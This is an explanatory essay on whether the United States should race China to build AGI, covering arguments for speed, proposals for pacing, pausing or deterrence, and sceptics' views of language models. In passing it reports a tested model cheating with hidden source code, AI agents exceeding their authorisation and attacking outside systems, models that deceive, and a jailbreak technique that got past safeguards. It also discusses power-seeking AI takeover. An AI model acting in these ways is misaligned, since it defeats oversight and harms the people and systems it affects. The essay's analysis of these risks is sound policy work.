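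Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage. Its case therefore doesn't depend on anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. That makes it easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's case, but a weaker reason to accept large risks for the sake of speed.

The two also disagree about what holds China back. Anthropic thinks the main constraint is chips. It cites one estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and another that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China might well make enough adequate chips within a few years and could build power stations faster than the United States. He was more worried that China would steal American algorithms.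 Anthropic has a commercial interest in its view because tighter controls would restrict some of its competitors.

### The case for speed, and for a margin

Some supporting arguments favour building AI quickly, whoever builds it first. If AI can do decades of medical research in a few years, a delay means that people die whom the new treatments would have saved. Forethought's forecast of technologies arriving in quick succession includes both miracle drugs and new bioweapons. The medical argument gives a reason to build AI soon but little reason to build it first, because a patient benefits just as much from a drug that a rival country invents.

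Another argument is that safety researchers need very capable models to study, because some failures may appear only in those models. Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building frontier models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model cheated by using hidden source code that a weaker model might never have found. Still, researchers could study a frontier model for a year before anyone built the next one. Their need for access is a reason to build capable models and let outsiders test them, but it does not determine how quickly companies should replace them.

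The most important supporting argument is that a country with a large lead has time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by 18 months, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. On this view, people who care about safety should want the more careful side to have a large lead.

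Anthropic offers evidence that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any results from safety evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show a difference in protection against misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about which country's companies would keep control of a superintelligence, which no company has yet had to do.

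The argument also assumes that the leader will use its head start to work on safety. A government that believes a few months could decide everything will find it hard to give up six months for that work. Aschenbrenner regards an early treaty as fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He wants the United States to pull clearly ahead first, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. China would have to trust that promise when it could no longer enforce it. Amodei, who also wants democracies to lead, has since called for the industry to pace its development.

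### The argument in Washington

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially endorsed the racing view five months after Aschenbrenner's essays. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) first recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

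The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of the definition comes close to superintelligence, so Congress would be funding a project with a much more distant and dangerous goal than automating ordinary office work.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI. It predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is closer to the continuing contest Anthropic describes than to a race for a single invention.

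Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", and that America's defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. President Trump had warned in late August that the backlash against such projects could give China the upper hand.

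Bessent has also stated the prisoner's dilemma briefly. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." His argument depends on the claim about China, for which he offered no evidence there.

His diplomacy follows Aschenbrenner's advice to negotiate from ahead. In May he said that the United States and China could discuss AI only because the United States was in the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By November the two countries had set up a dialogue to exchange methods of testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

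### Policies the argument supports

| Policy | Intended effect on the race | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Slow China's training and research | Anthropic, Bessent |
| Measures against distillation | Stop Chinese companies copying American models | Anthropic |
| Tighter security at AI companies | Prevent theft of algorithms and finished models | Aschenbrenner |
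| Federal contracts and priority supplies | Speed up American development | The Commission |
| Lighter regulation and faster data centre construction | Speed up American development | AI Action Plan |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | Keep other countries from depending on Chinese systems | Anthropic, AI Action Plan |

The first three policies widen the lead without making American companies go faster, so people who want to slow AI down can support them too. Lighter regulation widens the lead by speeding those companies up, which may use up the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide.

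The administration does not apply the argument consistently. Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Yet when reporters asked him in May about reports that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several Chinese companies, he replied only that there had been "a lot of back and forth". He also told the committee that he wanted more open models, partly to stop large companies from shaping regulation to suit themselves, but Chinese developers can download those models as easily as American developers can. Both positions may make commercial sense, but they are hard to reconcile with the belief that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

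## The case for slowing down even if AGI is close

People who expect AGI soon but oppose racing to build it argue that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, most of which would harm the winner as well as the loser. They disagree about what to do instead. Amodei wants companies to slow down somewhat and governments to make sure they do. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China. Others want rival states to deter each other by threatening sabotage.

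### Five separate dangers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. They list five such risks from AI:

1. Takeover by misaligned AI. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI may seek more and more of it until humans can no longer take it back.
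2. Misuse. A person or group gains control of an AGI that obeys orders and uses it to dominate everyone else.
3. Preventive war. A state attacks because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Accumulated disruption. Rapid advances in AI cause one shock after another, none of them fatal, until weakened institutions fail together.
5. Gradual loss of power to AI. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because those that refuse fall behind. Each AI may do exactly what its owner wants, and people still end up with no real control over their society.

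The five rest on different assumptions, so a good reason to dismiss one is rarely a good reason to dismiss the rest. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of happening and they are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If engineers then solve alignment and rule out a takeover by misaligned AI, the chance falls only to about 19 percent. It might fall even less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that reducing the risk of takeover could increase the risk of misuse, since an AI that reliably does what it is told is also a better tool for a would-be dictator.

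The five risks partly depend on the same assumptions. All of them require AI to become much more capable, which people who want to race already accept. Misuse and preventive war, as defined here, also depend on AGI giving its holder a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy can therefore discount both, although a mistaken belief in such an advantage is enough to start a war.

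It also matters how much of each risk comes from racing. A racing state puts speed ahead of caution almost by definition, which directly adds to the risks of takeover and war. But ordinary competition between companies could cause the gradual loss of power even if no government were racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that all of these dangers remain even after the first AGI is running safely. Misalignment could appear in a later, more powerful system, and a government that keeps AGI out of the wrong hands for years could still fail later. A country that wins the race would have to keep avoiding all five dangers, which limits how freely it could use its AGI.

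### What a race does to safety work

People who favour speed argue that safety researchers need very capable models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of the necessary work is political. No advance in machine learning will settle what China and the United States would promise each other so that the loser of a race has no reason to attack. Legislation and public debate need time and openness, but racing companies and governments have strong reasons to keep their research secret.

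For the technical work, they borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range. Researchers test models partly to find out when the frontier is about to exceed that range. But a warning is useful only if the developer can stop when it gets one, and a developer in a close race may decide that stopping would put it too far behind.

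A race also gives researchers less time to study each model. If it doubles the speed of development, a model that would have been the best in the world for a year keeps that position for six months, and researchers have half as long to learn from it before something more dangerous replaces it. Faster progress would also provide better AI assistants for safety research, which might make up for the lost time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to use most of that AI labour to raise capabilities and fend off rivals. Nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, so a state that races is betting that making AI safe is fairly easy.

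### Losing, fighting and losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the argument to relations between the United States and China. It warns American policymakers that the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether.

The simplest risk of racing is losing, but people who urge America to race seldom dwell on it. At most one country can win. If American racing persuades China to make an all-out effort it would not otherwise have made, America may lose to a competitor its own policy created.

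War becomes more likely partly because a rival's AI capability is hard to measure. A government can estimate how many missiles its rival has, but tests of AI capability are imprecise, and an AI system could already have broken into the other side's military networks without anyone noticing. Two governments could therefore see much the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. Automated weapons would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

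Rendall and his co-authors doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI today, because most policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power to stop its computer research would look absurd. They think this could change if one country saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the other. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence also leaves governments unprepared for AI that escapes human control.

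This danger gives them an answer to Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to pull far ahead and then offer China terms. His plan requires China to do nothing as the United States approaches a decisive advantage, even though China would still have the means to strike.

Loss of control becomes more likely as more groups race, even if all of them mean well, because the least cautious group decides for everyone. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each decide whether a dangerous design is safe to build, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent.

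People still disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey is weak evidence about extinction, because an AI could seek power and fail to get it, but it suggests that many people in the field take the argument's starting point seriously.

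### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that AI agents at several companies had gone beyond what they were authorised to do during 2026, in some cases by attacking outside computer systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

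Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would know what to do with more time. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

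His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. They check how the company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since some forms of coordination face legal obstacles.
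3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Since the evaluators are supposed to verify all the other commitments, gaps in their access weaken the whole plan.

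On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model even if the company meant to use it only internally. His most original proposal is a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could make it much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which no human intervenes in the process or understands it.

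Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days, and is an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company has also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted this, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

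Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei should not set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Slowing everyone down could benefit a company that is already ahead. But Amodei is also asking for a law that would bind Anthropic, and he wrote in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. A fairer complaint is that Anthropic chooses how long to wait until such a law exists, and it chose to wait less than a quarter of the shortest period it recommends for others.

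### Why the AI Futures Project wants a pause first

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would gain very little time. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pre-training would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

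A wait of up to 90 days after every new model adds up to only two months because researchers keep working during the wait, with the help of the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work at 2 times their normal pace and the new one at 2.5 times. In a 75-day wait they do 150 days' worth of normal work instead of 187.5. The new model would let them make up the missing 37.5 days' worth in 15 days. Each generation of models therefore delays them by 15 days rather than 75, and it takes four generations for the delay to reach two months.

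Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a group that already wanted a longer slowdown. But he was generous to Amodei in assuming that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The wait could also have benefits besides the delay itself. Evaluators would have time to examine a new model before it started work on its successor, and companies would get practice at holding a model back.

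The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland does not believe the American lead over China is nearly that long, so he thinks a sufficient slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback accepts part of the racing view, because the American pace would depend on China's.

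The AI Futures Project puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation in its *AI 2040* plan, but accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic rules may have to come first. For those rules, Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking individual models until they are safe enough. He expects decisions to block a model to involve contested judgments, because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well.

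Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Such an agreement would remove the worry about authoritarian states but would not address Amodei's other two reasons. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for Amodei's confidence that AI can be built safely.

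Some critics reject pacing altogether. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison is persuasive if the edge could be anywhere. Amodei assumes that developers can foresee some dangers and that slowing down lets them foresee more, which is why he emphasizes evaluators and testing so heavily.

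### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They think rival states can stop each other from building superintelligence even if they don't trust each other. Each would watch the other's largest AI projects. If a project seemed likely to produce superintelligence, the rival would disable it by covert sabotage if possible, by open cyberattack if necessary, and by bombing the data centre as a last resort. Each side would know this and hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

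The main objection is that the threats could lead to the war they are meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that companies and governments will keep improving the security of important AI projects. If security improves enough, sabotage and cyberattacks will stop working, and the only threat left will be a missile strike. A government might then wrongly conclude that its rival was secretly training a superintelligence at a particular site, and strike first. Both sides also have to understand the rules, and nuclear history shows that someone may not know them.

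The doubts Rendall and his co-authors raise about preventive war apply here too. If neither power would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre, a first strike is less likely, but the threat of one is also less likely to deter anyone.

Deterrence would probably not last either. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the number of machines needed to train a model of a given ability, so a dangerous project might eventually not need a data centre large enough for a rival to find and hit. Another worry is that states that deter each other in this way would want AI systems trained to outwit a powerful opponent, which is poor preparation for obeying people.

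Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. Deterrence might at least gain time to negotiate, unless the hostility it caused made negotiation impossible.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Amodei takes it seriously. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he combined his call for pacing with calls for better protection against model theft and for the chip controls and measures against distillation that Anthropic already favoured. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

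That answer works for short delays such as a 14-day wait, but it is less convincing for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is only 12 to 24 months, so a slowdown of that length could use up most or all of it unless China slowed down too. Amodei's plan therefore depends more on its third step, the agreement with China, than his emphasis on companies and democracies suggests.

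Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection by denying that China's behaviour is fixed. Racing gives a rival a reason to race, so the prediction that the other side will race can be self-fulfilling. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they think no state is ever in that position. This leaves a gap, since many American officials believe the United States is.

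They instead propose an agreement that doesn't depend on trust. The largest models still need huge data centres, which inspectors can monitor fairly easily. A state that broke the agreement would face penalties such as severe economic sanctions. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to outweigh the temptation of a decisive advantage. Inspectors might also learn secrets that the inspected country has good reason to protect.

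Some cooperation would not require either country to slow down. Rendall and his co-authors point out that neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains by sharing what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods that make AI more obedient is riskier, because they would also make it more useful to a rival's army.

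The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites a more recent precedent, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese governments that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. The agreement shows that they can address a shared danger while remaining rivals. But it was easy to reach, since neither had to give up any advantage in AI.

A few critics question whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that those other factors stopped mattering.

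### What governments did

President Trump rejected the call to slow down within days of the September essay. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark that Rendall and his co-authors quote, and insisted that America was leading and would continue to lead.

Chinese critics also dismissed Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He attributes the phrase to President Xi Jinping, but the criticism he quotes at length is from the Global Times, a state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, because Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips. Those restrictions make pacing acceptable to Americans who fear China, but they also give the Chinese government a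 reason to refuse to take part.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

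In September, the United States and China agreed to set up the channel for reporting AI incidents mentioned in the last section. Amodei praised the channel, although the talks commit neither country to slow down. Such a channel helps governments avoid misunderstandings after something has gone wrong, which could matter a great deal if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. The Korea Times suggests extending such talks to loss of control and recursive self-improvement, the two dangers that led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

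## The case that language models only predict patterns

People who want to race to AGI and people who want to slow down mostly agree that it could arrive soon. Sceptics often reply to both that language models only predict patterns. They may mean that a model does not understand the words it produces, that it fails on problems unlike those in its training data, or that its design makes long answers go wrong. Some critics of the race separately claim that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. A person can accept any one of these four claims and reject the rest, and each has different consequences for the race.

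### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about understanding in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the visible or audible signs of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation between those signs and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its data never includes the things outside language that the signs relate to.

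They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and listens. It knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

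The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult, she sends building instructions and asks how it works on the other island. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to praise such inventions, so it does the same, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks for help making a weapon from some sticks she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful reply depends on what sticks and bears are like, and the octopus has no earlier exchange close enough to imitate.

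The octopus lacks understanding even while the small talk goes well, but this shows as a limit on what it can do only when it is asked for help with the bear. That limit matters for AGI dates because AGI is usually defined by performance. Under those definitions, a model that did every intellectual job well without understanding a word would still be AGI. The bear is also an easier test for a real model than for the octopus, which had heard only two people chatting. A frontier model's training text includes a great deal about bears and weapons, so a good answer might show understanding or only that somebody had written something similar.

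Critics reply that "understanding" covers several abilities. According to *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), text is enough for learning how words and ideas relate to each other, but acting in the world also takes motor skills and a way to connect them to words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, citing evidence that a simple linear transformation can align what one model learns from text with what another learns from images. Similarly, someone who knew only the distances between a hundred unnamed towns could often identify the towns by comparing the pattern with a map. If text preserves that much of the world's structure, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment might learn more about coconuts than they allow.

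Their argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Developers now train many models on both text and images, and reinforcement learning rewards them for writing programs that work. What a program does when it runs is a large part of what it means, so at least in software, training gives models some of the access to meaning that the octopus lacked.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a stochastic parrot combines words according to how likely they are to appear together, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other problems with large models, such as their energy use and training data too large to check for prejudice. It also warns that readers instinctively look for an author's intention behind fluent text, even when there is none.

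Bender has not softened her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat both the promise and the fear of superintelligence as hype. They see nothing to win in a race to AGI and think talk of one distracts from the harm AI companies already do. But a system can be dangerous without understanding anything, as computer viruses are. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's network would do the same damage whether or not it understood what it was doing.

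### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, thinks most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill is only the product of intelligence, and developers can also produce it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. In much simplified form, his measure is

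intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the knowledge built into a system before it starts learning, and experience is the data it receives while learning. Generalising is harder the further a task departs from that experience. Suppose two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent because it needed far less experience to reach that skill.

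By this standard, a language model's exam results are weak evidence of intelligence, because its training text covers so much that most exam questions resemble something in it. The model can answer them by interpolating, roughly as one estimates a value between two known points on a curve. Chollet therefore designed the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and memorised answers help little.

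*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits Chollet's approach with being hard to satisfy just by adding training data, but warns that such a test may measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Chollet's distinction is also less relevant to the race when a model that learns inefficiently can still do useful work. If a model needs a million times as many examples as a law student but then drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, its owner can run thousands of copies. The distinction matters more where examples are scarce, as in frontier science or a war against an enemy who tries something new.

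Chollet made a large concession in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on his original puzzles. He called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though he denied that it was AGI. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that explains a set of examples. His criticism now applies much better to next-token prediction on its own than to the reasoning models that developers build on top of it, so it gives less reason than it once did to expect a long wait for AGI.

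The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s. In one experiment he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy every digit. The network had learned to handle each digit separately, and the last digit was always 0 in its training examples. Marcus concluded that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks.

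He now applies the point to reliability. A model may solve a problem many times and then fail on a slightly unusual version, and the user can't easily tell which answer is wrong. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he argued that making language models larger would not lead to AGI and that researchers should draw more on cognitive science. He has also bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

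Marcus accepts that models have improved, but he attributes much of the improvement to methods he recommended. In July 2025 he wrote that models that write and run code had vindicated his argument for combining networks with symbols. That is a fair point, but it weakens his case that artificial general intelligence is far off. A network that can't copy an odd number may be able to write a one-line program that does, and a state or company in a race cares only whether the whole system works.

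Unreliability would affect some uses of AI much more than others. Marcus's objection adds to the doubts about whether the first country to build AGI could quickly disarm a nuclear-armed rival. It matters less in AI research, where a failed experiment wastes some computing time and researchers can often check a successful result.

### Do small errors doom long answers?

LeCun's best-known objection concerns the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, including any mistakes. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing later can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

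P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Better training can reduce e, but for any fixed e above zero, the probability of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that models of this kind are doomed.

The formula is correct only if errors are independent and permanent, and in practice they are neither. PPC Land reports that LeCun's slides for a New York University seminar include the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

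The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a process in which a model can go off track and recover. If the model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and recovers with probability 0.01, it has about a 91 percent chance of being on track after 1,000 tokens, and the same chance after 10,000. These rates are invented, and Miranda presents the process as a hypothesis to test on real systems. But the comparison shows that even a small chance of recovery keeps the probability of being on track from falling toward zero. This is enough only when the final result is all that matters, and it wouldn't help an agent that had already sent a payment to the wrong account.

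Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the other assumption. They argue that errors cluster at a few key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the total, that determine a fact or a logical step. The rest mostly follow from grammar and context. But clustering alone does not make long answers reliable. If 90 key tokens in an answer of 1,000 are each wrong 1.1 percent of the time and all the others are right, the whole answer is correct only 37 percent of the time.

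The improvement comes if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If an answer becomes ten times longer but still has 90 key tokens, the chance of success stays at 37 percent. If the number grows with the square root of length, the chance falls to about 4 percent, still far better than one in 22,000. Arbuzov and his co-authors assume slower growth, but the main measurement they cite, that about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text are key, doesn't establish it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

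*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a newer, more formal version of LeCun's argument, based on a mismatch between training and use. During the first stage of training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors, and may have had little practice at recovering from them. The proof still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable for an answer the model can't revise, but much less so for an agent that can test its code and fix the bugs. Reinforcement learning also reduces the mismatch by giving a model practice on its own attempts.

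### What LeCun says now

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models. He therefore has a commercial interest in language models failing. He now bases his case less on compounding errors than on the difficulty of the physical world. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his remarks in Seoul on 12 October. He said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks this shows that machines find language much easier than the real world, which is far less predictable.

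LeCun's alternative is a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A planner can then test many actions in the model and choose the one with the best predicted result. He wants such systems to learn from video and other sensor data, and to predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. In an April lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

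The Decoder reports that LeCun grants that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form, and in Seoul he said they excel at programming and mathematics. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming "really good at generating code" but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the idea that compounding errors make every long answer fail, since a single wrong token can break a program or a proof.

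They also do not rule out Aschenbrenner's route to superintelligence through automated AI research. If language models become very good at programming and mathematics, they might help researchers find the architecture LeCun is looking for, even if the models themselves can never reach human level. LeCun could still be right that the missing ideas are hard to find and that better programming will not produce them.

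LeCun forecasts that in five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Even on his most optimistic view, then, AGI would arrive after April 2031, and he expects it to be harder than people think. If he is right, the United States and China are spending heavily on a race that neither can win with language models. A later race to build world models could still be winner-take-all, and the largest data centres might help in that race too.

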